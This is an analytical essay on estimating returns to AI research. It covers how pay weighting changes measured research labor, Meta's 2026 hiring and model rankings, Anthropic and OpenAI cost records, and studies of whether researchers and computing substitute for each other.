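Meta has also misjudged a whole team. In late June 2026 it hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI safety startup, then let them go about three months later. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a clash of working styles. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned". Meta had presumably studied the team's record before hiring it, but the record didn't show how well its members would work with Meta's own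 staff.

Meta's models improved a great deal. On September 2, 2026, its Muse Spark 1.3 came third on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two Anthropic models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full tied for second place in October. It scored 56, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

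Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index so that 60% of it used tests with private questions or answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, with scores of up to 58, and a Google model came next at 50. Meta's best model therefore scored no more than 50. Muse Wonder, the version that Meta sells to developers, scored 44. Its earlier rank may have been partly due to its performance on public tests, which AI companies can prepare for.

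Meta did better on cost. Its small model Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task, while Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.41 per task for the same score, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Low costs are more relevant than a high rank for estimating r, but a company can also lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, so prices are only a rough guide to efficiency.

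The expensive recruits' contribution to this recovery is hard to separate from that of Meta's thousands of other employees and the tens of billions of dollars a year it was spending on data centers, because nobody can observe what Meta would have built without the new hires. Comparisons with other labs don't show how much the recruits mattered either. OpenAI lost at least ten researchers to Meta and still had one of the two best models on the revised index. Anthropic, which had the best one, had lost few people to Meta, so its success is little evidence of what the recruits were worth.

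The effects needed to justify the offers are also too small to see in such rankings. If Meta paid 16 recruits an average of $25 million a year, they would cost $400 million a year. A company that spends $50 billion a year on data centers would recoup that if the recruits made its computing 0.8% more productive. When software efficiency triples every year, a 0.8% gain amounts to less than three days of progress. A result twice or half as good as Meta hoped would make no visible difference to an index score, so nobody can tell from Meta's later models whether it overpaid or underpaid these researchers.

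## How pay weighting changes measured growth and estimated returns

A company's wage bill is its headcount times its average pay, so it can grow because the company employs more people or because it pays each of them more. With growth rates in logarithms, the two parts add up exactly:

g_W = g_N + g_w

g_W is the growth of the wage bill, g_N the growth of headcount and g_w the growth of average pay. Each is the natural logarithm of a growth factor, so a doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is 1.10. Ordinary percentages don't add up in this way. A company with twice the staff on twice the pay has a wage bill 300% larger, although each part rose by only 100%.

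A headcount ignores pay growth altogether. Dividing the wage bill by an outside skilled wage treats all pay growth beyond that wage as extra labor. To cover the cases in between, let α be the share of pay growth, beyond growth in the general skilled wage (g_o), that reflects more or better labor. Then:

g_L = g_N + α · (g_w − g_o)

g_L is the growth of labor. Setting α to 0 gives the headcount, and setting it to 1 gives the wage bill divided by the outside wage. If labor is the only research input, r is g_A/g_L, the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of labor.

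### What makes α high or low

α is near 0 when the same people earn more for the same work. OpenAI's award to about 1,000 existing staff in August 2025 is an example, because it raised the wage bill without adding anyone. Bidding by rivals, a share of higher profits and compensation for lost freedom to publish all work the same way. So does a bigger computing budget that makes a researcher's judgment more valuable, since research input already includes the computing.

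α is near 1 when pay rises because the staff get better. Suppose a lab replaces ten researchers on $500,000 with ten on $1 million who each do twice as much. Average pay and labor both double, so if outside wages haven't moved, α is exactly 1. Promotions that reflect real experience, longer hours and a shift toward senior grades also raise it.

Outsiders could probably get their best evidence of α by comparing average pay growth with the raises of people who stayed. Newcomers' pay in their previous jobs would help show whether they are better or just had more bargaining power.

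α can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If average pay doubles relative to outside wages while a hiring rush lowers average quality by 10%, α is about −0.15. It is above 1 if a famous lab attracts much better people into the same pay bands.

### Returns at the two-type lab

The hypothetical lab with ordinary researchers and stars shows how much α matters. In log terms, its headcount grew by 0.42 in the year and its average pay by 0.88. Outside wages grew by 0.04, so the extra pay growth that α divides is 0.84. Suppose software efficiency tripled in the same year, so g_A is 1.10.

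| α | Growth factor of labor | r | Output of a new hire relative to existing staff in the same grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.87 | 4.3 |

These numbers are illustrative and say nothing about the true value of r. They do show that one set of staff and pay records can support either an r far above 1 or an r below it. The value of α at which r equals 1 is:

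α\* = (g_A − g_N) / (g_w − g_o)

For this lab α\* is about 0.81.

The last column helps in judging whether an α that high is believable. It assumes that the original 105 people did the same work in both years, so any improvement came from the 55 newcomers, and it values the grades at year-1 wages. For r to fall to 1, labor has to triple, which would require each newcomer to do about 3.4 times as much as an existing colleague in the same grade. Some recruits may be that good, but it is hard to believe that all 55 are, when 50 of them are ordinary researchers. The 3.4 figure could be lower if the existing staff also improved during the year.

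The composition index described earlier gave labor growth of 1.64, which corresponds to an α of 0.09 and an r of 2.2. If we assume instead that stars were twice as good in year 2 as in year 1, α is about 0.34 and r is 1.6. So in this example, moderate improvements in quality lower r a good deal but leave it well above 1.

### Growth rates from company accounts

Real companies' accounts allow the same comparison, but the results aren't estimates of r for either company. The accounts cover all staff, not only researchers, and the assumed tripling of efficiency is a rough figure for the industry.

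Anthropic's recorded personnel costs grew 5.9-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its headcount grew about 2.7-fold if hiring was steady. EconoTimes reports that share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million. The remaining $200 million or so of the increase was presumably benefits, payroll taxes and similar costs. Personnel costs other than share-based pay were about $0.96 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $0.24 billion a year earlier and roughly fourfold growth. Because the published figures are rounded, that growth could be anywhere from 3.2-fold to 4.9-fold.

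Staff costs at OpenAI's British subsidiary grew 4.25-fold between 2024 and 2025, but there is no firm headcount for 2024. The subsidiary averaged 110 staff in 2025, and Ingham mentions that OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London in April 2026. If headcount grew at a steady rate, the 2024 average was about 52, so headcount and cost per person each slightly more than doubled. The 2024 headcount is a guess from two data points, and some of the 200 may have worked for other parts of OpenAI.

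The table assumes that outside skilled wages rose by 4% in both cases and deducts this from every series except headcount.

| Series | Growth factor | r if efficiency tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, headcount (estimated) | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, pay without shares | about 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic, recorded personnel cost | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI UK, headcount (estimated) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI UK, research and development cost | 2.4 | 1.3 |
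| OpenAI UK, recorded staff cost | 4.25 | 0.8 |

At both companies, r is above 1 when estimated from headcount and below 1 when estimated from recorded cost. But α plays a very different role than it does at the hypothetical lab. Anthropic's headcount alone grew at almost the rate assumed for software efficiency, so α\* is only 0.15. This means r would fall to 1 if the average newcomer did just 19% more than the average existing employee. At OpenAI's British arm, α\* is about 0.5.

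Share awards account for about half of the gap between Anthropic's headcount growth and its cost growth. The other half comes from growth in cash pay, which rose from about $0.4 million to $0.6 million per person a year. Cash pay depends less on share valuations and the timing of share expense, so its growth is more believable, but it leaves out part of what the company offers. At the British arm, growth in wages and salaries depends on how much of the 2024 total was shares. If wages were half of that total, they grew 2.9-fold. If they were a third, as in 2025, they grew as fast as total costs.

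Sales staff distort the results less obviously, because they inflate both the headcount and the wage bill. In the earlier example, where researchers fell from 40% to 30% of Anthropic's staff, the research wage bill grew 4.9-fold but the number of researchers only doubled. This gives an r of 1.6 by headcount and 0.7 by wage bill, and raises α\* from 0.15 to 0.46. Removing the sales staff therefore widens the range of r, and r is above 1 for many more values of α than in the raw accounts.

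The British accounts point the same way, since research and development costs there grew only slightly faster than the estimated headcount.

### The pace of software progress

The numerator of r is at least as uncertain as the denominator. Forethought starts from an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every four months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses the midpoint, six months. Running costs matter more than training compute for an intelligence explosion, because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

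The next table shows what each pace does to r. Each range runs from α = 1 to α = 0.

| Efficiency doubles every | Growth per year | r, two-type lab | r, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 0.5–1.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 0.8–2.5 | 0.6–1.1 |
| 7.6 months (a tripling each year) | 3-fold | 0.9–2.6 | 0.6–1.1 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1.1–3.3 | 0.8–1.4 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.7–4.9 | 1.2–2.1 |

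For every α between 0 and 1, Anthropic's r stays below 1 at the slowest rate and above 1 at the fastest. The treatment of pay determines whether r is above or below 1 only at the rates in between, which include most current estimates.

Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and before any later refinement, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' scores on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156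 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

It would be a mistake to multiply software progress by seven. A model's loss depends on the computing used to train it as well as on the efficiency of the software:

yearly fall in loss = b · (g_C + g_A)

g_C is the growth of training computing and b is the fall in loss that each log point of growth brings. If b had stayed the same and software had done all the work in both periods, a tripling each year before 2026 would imply growth of about 2,400-fold a year afterward. The two-type lab's r would be 6.2 even at α = 1, and nobody would need to worry about how to count pay.

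Larger training runs explain some of the change. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then had a lot of unused computing power to exploit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the kink in the chart came from OpenAI working through a backlog, and ordinary human research is enough to explain it.

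The slow years before the kink are also a poor baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same although they came out nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Pretraining loss doesn't measure those gains, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The loss record therefore understates software progress before 2026 and exaggerates the contrast with what followed. thezvi also mentions doubts about the small test sample and about a change in how the models divide text into units, but thinks the acceleration is probably real.

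Broader measures of ability show a smaller change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of comments dated 2024, though this one is much later) that this was a speedup at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. On this account, each company's progress roughly doubled in pace once, probably when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. The index shows no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

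A doubling in pace is therefore easier to defend than a sevenfold increase. The loss data roughly agree if the recent gains are averaged over the whole record. The loss fell by about 0.045 a year from 2022 to late 2026, twice the earlier rate. If efficiency growth doubled from threefold to ninefold a year, r would be at least 1.7 for the two-type lab and 1.3 for Anthropic, whatever the value of α. That assumption is probably too generous, because scores on an ability index don't measure efficiency, more computing contributed to both records, and the estimate of a tripling dates from 2026 and may already include some of the speedup. Still, the new evidence raises the whole range of estimates for r and makes it less likely that the treatment of pay alone determines whether r is above 1.

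It also makes labor records a worse guide to research input. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If agents and extra experiments produced part of the recent progress, dividing all of it by the growth of human labor overestimates r.

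### Errors in level and errors in growth

However high the pay premium at AI companies is, it does no harm to estimates of r as long as it is steady. Suppose measured labor is k times true labor, where k reflects everything that lifts pay above contribution. Then:

measured growth = true growth + growth of k

If k is 10 every year, measured labor is ten times too large, but its growth rate is correct. If k rises from 5 to 10, the increase adds a total of 0.69 to measured growth, and the error in the annual growth rate depends on how many years the increase takes. At the two-type lab, with true growth equal to the headcount's 0.42 a year, doubling k in one year would cut the estimated r from 2.6 to 1.0. Doubling k over ten years, with the same true growth rate, would add 0.07 a year to measured growth and cut r only to 2.2.

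A constant pay premium cancels out of measured growth only if it is the same for everyone or the mix of staff stays the same. Suppose the lab's stars always earned twice what their contribution justified, while ordinary researchers were paid in line with theirs. The error for each person is constant, but the error in the total grew because the stars' share of the wage bill grew. Correcting it raises the r based on the wage bill from 0.87 to 1.01. The composition index is less sensitive, with its r rising from 2.2 to 2.4 when the stars' weight is halved.

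### Why one year of rising pay is a poor basis for r

The error in measured growth is largest over a single year of a pay surge, when k changes quickly. Share accounting adds to the problem. OpenAI's share-based pay grew more than fivefold in 2024 and by about a third in 2025. An analyst who used it to measure labor and assumed that efficiency tripled each year would estimate r at no more than 0.7 for 2024 and about 4 for 2025. The returns to research could not have changed that much in a year. The estimate for the two years together is about 1.2.

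Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026 were only about 8% above the average quarter in the first half of the year, although average headcount had risen by more than 40%. Annualized, that growth in costs would give an r of around 6, compared with 0.6 for the year before.

Research also takes time to show results. If gw is right about the backlog, the efficiency gains of 2026 came partly from work that OpenAI paid for in 2024 and 2025. Dividing those gains by the growth of the 2026 wage bill compares results from one period with effort from another.

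The formula for r assumes steady growth, so applying it to a single unusual year can give a wrong estimate even with perfect data on labor. Suppose the true r is 1 in a field where labor and efficiency have both doubled every year. For simplicity, suppose also that progress is proportional to labor (λ = 1 and φ = 0). Labor then quadruples in one year, with no change in pay premiums. Efficiency rises only 2.5-fold that year, because much of the new labor arrives late and has little time to contribute. The estimated r is ln 2.5/ln 4, or 0.66. A pay surge that reflected a true surge in labor would therefore also make research returns look too low.

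Longer records reduce all these errors. Over the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied, the number of AI researchers in industry grew 2.4-fold, while their average pay rose only about 30%. Counting that whole pay rise as extra labor would lower an estimate of r by at most 23%, compared with two-thirds at the two-type lab when α moves from 0 to 1.

Most published estimates for software come from longer records of this kind. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI measured input as a headcount of authors publishing relevant work. The median estimate of r is above 1 in all four cases. Weighting authors by pay could lower a median that is only slightly above 1 to below 1. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish would not change, because it measured input there as the number of tests developers ran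 on proposed improvements.

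## Pay set against the price of computing

Pay is a price as well as a measure of labor. A lab that wants faster progress can hire researchers or buy computing, and its choice should depend on what each costs. Labs' past choices may show how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. This matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI labor would grow quickly while the number of chips stayed the same.

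For this purpose, pay doesn't have to match contribution. A raise from a bidding war adds nothing to a researcher's work, but it makes researchers more expensive relative to chips, and a lab that watches its costs should respond.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that response as the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. Suppose the price of computing halves while pay stays the same. If σ is 2, the lab will use four times as much computing per researcher, and computing's share of its budget will rise. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and that share will fall. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

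### How Whitfill and Wu estimate substitution

Whitfill and Wu assume that a lab decides how much research it wants and then finds the cheapest mix of computing and people that will produce it. The lab minimizes w·H + r·K, where H is the number of people, w is their average pay and K is research compute. In this section's formulas, r is the rental price of computing, not the returns parameter. Research input has the form

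F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·H^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ sets the importance of computing. At the cheapest mix, one more dollar buys the same amount of research whether the lab spends it on chips or on people. The ratio of the two marginal contributions then equals the ratio of the two prices:

γ/(1−γ) · (K/H)^(−1/σ) = r/w

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that data can test:

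ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so that permanent differences between companies don't affect the slope.

They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, though those years add up to only 25. The price of computing is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed. They estimate research compute by taking estimates of the computing that went into each company's published models and assuming that research used a third as much. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they call the result their coarsest variable.

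The pay figures come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which is about half the observations. The rest are estimated from a mid-level researcher's salary, on the assumption that salary is 40% of total compensation. OpenAI's series therefore switches after 2018 from the average cost of all staff to the estimated pay of one grade.

### Two opposite answers

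This equation gives a σ of 2.58, so computing and people look like strong substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to people, and the labs' computing per employee grew by an even larger factor.

But a given amount of computing buys fewer useful experiments if each experiment has to be about as large as the newest models. If research compute grows tenfold while the largest training run grows twentyfold, a lab can run only half as many experiments at full scale. Whitfill and Wu's other version therefore replaces K with the number of such experiments, which is proportional to K divided by training compute. The equation becomes

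ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln(training compute) + constant

and σ comes out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, people and experiments are like drivers and taxis, and extra drivers are useless without more taxis.

| | Raw computing | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10 |
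| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Standard error allowing for poor data | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| σ, 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| σ, without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| σ, DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| σ, with different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Even with the larger standard errors, the 95% ranges for the two main estimates lie on opposite sides of 1. The paper describes the alternative estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the 0.89 estimate makes computing and people complements, so the raw result depends on how one prices computing.

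If σ is above 1, AI labor can keep making up for missing experiments, and runaway progress requires only a returns parameter above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the returns parameter multiplied by labor's share of the research budget must be above 1, so if labor's share were 40%, the returns parameter would have to exceed 2.5.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, but the limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limit for a lab where computing and labor have equal weight. Unlimited labor would not speed up progress if σ is 0, and would speed it up at most twofold if σ is 0.5, about sixfold if it is 0.71, and 32-fold if it is 0.83. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because a limit below tenfold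 seems implausible when unlimited brilliant researchers could redesign every experiment. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which of their versions is right. The raw version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. When they first posted the work online, they leaned toward the frontier version and concluded that computing could be a major bottleneck, though they said the evidence hadn't changed their views much. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

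One reason to doubt the frontier estimate is that research compute in the data is always a third of training compute. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changes, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The regression can detect only whether headcount moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute. An estimate near zero means that it didn't, which is much weaker evidence than a record of labs running more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed.

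The ratio of one third also looks far too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest of OpenAI's research and development computing therefore cost about nine times as much as its final runs. An error of constant size would change only the regression's constant, but nobody has a long enough record to tell whether the error was constant.

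### How errors in pay carry through

If shares make up a growing part of pay, assuming that salary is always 40% of total compensation makes estimates of later wages too low. In the earlier example, salary stays the same but falls from 40% to 20% of the total, so true pay doubles while the estimate doesn't change. Suppose the price of computing meanwhile falls to a quarter of its old level and computing per employee rises sixfold.

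In this example, measured pay rises fourfold relative to the price of computing, so the estimate of σ is ln 6/ln 4, or 1.29. The true rise is eightfold, which gives ln 6/ln 8, or 0.86. Because the data understate the price change, the labs' response to it seems stronger than it was, and this error alone is enough to make complements look like substitutes.

It is unlikely to explain all of the 2.58 estimate, since most of the change in relative prices came from cheaper chips. OpenAI's expense for share awards grew more than fivefold in 2024, but leaving out that year hardly changes the result. The estimate for 2020 onward, 1.49, is more vulnerable because only four of its 16 observations have pay from company accounts. Its standard error of about 0.65 already makes it statistically indistinguishable from 1.

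Random errors in pay, by contrast, pull a regression slope toward zero, so bad wage data could explain some of the frontier result. It can't explain all of it, because DeepMind has the best wage data and the estimate for DeepMind alone is −0.01.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, with bigger computing budgets raising what researchers earn. Computing and pay would then rise together even at a lab that never replaces one with the other, and the raw estimate would be too high. To address this, Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using only the part of relative prices that local wages for skilled workers predict. They got 2.77 and 0.13, close to the original estimates. This check may not remove much of the problem, because local wages and computing both tend to rise every year.

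### Treating all labor as alike

The regression counts every employee equally, so it treats any rise in average pay as a higher price for the same labor. If the pay increase in the example came with researchers who were twice as good, the price of a unit of labor didn't rise. In that case, computing per unit of labor rose only threefold, the price of labor relative to computing rose fourfold, and the correct σ is ln 3/ln 4, or 0.79 instead of 0.86. This error is much smaller than the one from missing share pay.

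A more serious limitation is that past data mostly reflect changes in the number of workers. An intelligence explosion would also involve automated researchers that think faster and better than any person. When Whitfill and Wu posted their work, one commenter replied that faster and better thinking might substitute for computing even if extra workers don't, and that companies have never been able to buy much of it. Whitfill and Wu agreed that their model left out labor quality. Forethought makes the same objection and cites a survey of eight human AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

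Another reply changed Whitfill's view of how much σ matters. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each experiment also needs half as much computing, the chips can run twice as many experiments too. Because both inputs double, neither becomes a bottleneck, and runaway progress again requires only a returns parameter above 1, whatever σ is. But this holds only if labs keep experimenting on models of the same ability. If they use the gains to train ever more capable models and need experiments to match, the number of experiments doesn't grow.

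A third commenter calculated that the study's method implied OpenAI had spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when the true figure was at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that this error, too, would leave σ unchanged if it was unrelated to relative prices.

### Spending on staff and computing

Spending records can also show how much weight to give people and computing in a combined measure of research input. Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three companies.

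| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development computing | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | included in staff | $86 million | $48 million |
| Staff as a share of staff plus research computing | at most 41% | 25% | 28% |

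Anthropic's column relies on press reports from late 2025, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The staff share would be about 31% using the estimate of $1.8 billion in personnel costs from the later prospectus. All three figures include staff who do no research, so the researchers' share is lower.

These shares can serve as weights if a lab minimizes its costs and the recorded prices are what it would pay for a little more of each input. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that doubling every input doubles research input, but this doesn't restrict the model, because the exponent λ can account for any difference.

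The assumption about prices is harder to defend. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and that doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. A cost-minimizing company with those returns would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter estimated that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much, which is too low by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied with figures from The Information that put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a ratio of 0.7, which is still too low by a factor of 3.5. Fast hiring may have costs that don't appear in pay, and large buyers of chips get discounts, so recorded spending can be a poor guide to what the next researcher or chip costs.

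The $700 million also leaves out stock compensation, an expense of around $4.4 billion for OpenAI that year across all staff. Denain and Wu put research computing, without the final training runs, at about $4.5 billion instead of $1 billion. Depending on the figures used, staff accounted for 13% to 84% of OpenAI's combined spending on staff and research computing.

The weights matter little when both inputs grow at similar rates. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold in a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing grows 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic's research computing grew at that rate and labor has a weight of 30%, research input grew by 0.30 · 0.99 + 0.70 · 1.19, or 1.13 log points. With a weight of 50%, it grew by 1.09.

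How labor is measured also matters less when computing is included. If software efficiency tripled, the returns parameter is 0.97 using headcount and 0.81 using personnel costs divided by an outside wage. With labor as the only input, the same records gave 1.1 and 0.6.

The weights can change quickly. Judging by the revenue and loss that Rijo reports, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and personnel made up less than a tenth of them. Short-term computing contracts alone cost $5 billion, almost three times as much as personnel. Much of that computing served customers, but an analyst who kept using the 2025 shares could easily give labor too much weight.

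### Research labor that earns no wage

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did none of the labs' research work before 2025, and consider 2024 a borderline case. The assumption is clearly false for 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to AI coding work inside the company grew 100-fold in six months, while its use of AI agents, measured in units of text, grew about 22-fold. The share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI notes that these figures don't measure research progress on their own, but it also credits its GPT‑5.6 Sol model with autonomously making several efficiency improvements that paid software engineers would otherwise have made.

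A lab's wage bill does not include the work done by AI agents. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its AI agents do the work of another 100. If the agents' work grows 22-fold while the staff stays the same, total labor rises from 1,100 to 3,200 researchers' worth. Headcount and the wage bill do not grow, and people's share of the labor falls from 91% to 31%.

Spending on computing does include the cost of running the agents. Ideally, a measure of research input would separate the agents' work from experiments, because it does a different job and has been growing much faster. Cunningham and colleagues give the agents' work its own weight, but they found no public data on what companies spend on it.

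AI agents will also make later versions of the regression misleading. If agents take over work from people, computing per employee will rise. If pay rises in the same years, people and experiments will look like good substitutes, even though the change was from human labor to AI labor.

The agents may well raise researchers' pay. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a project has ten equally long steps, and a researcher finishes one project a month. If AI takes over eight of the steps, the same researcher can finish five projects a month. Competing labs might then pay the researcher up to five times as much, minus the cost of running the agents, even though the researcher is no better at the remaining two steps than before.

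If AI can later also do the last two steps, labs will no longer need the researcher, whose pay could fall to what they would earn elsewhere. A pay-weighted measure would then show research labor shrinking while research sped up.
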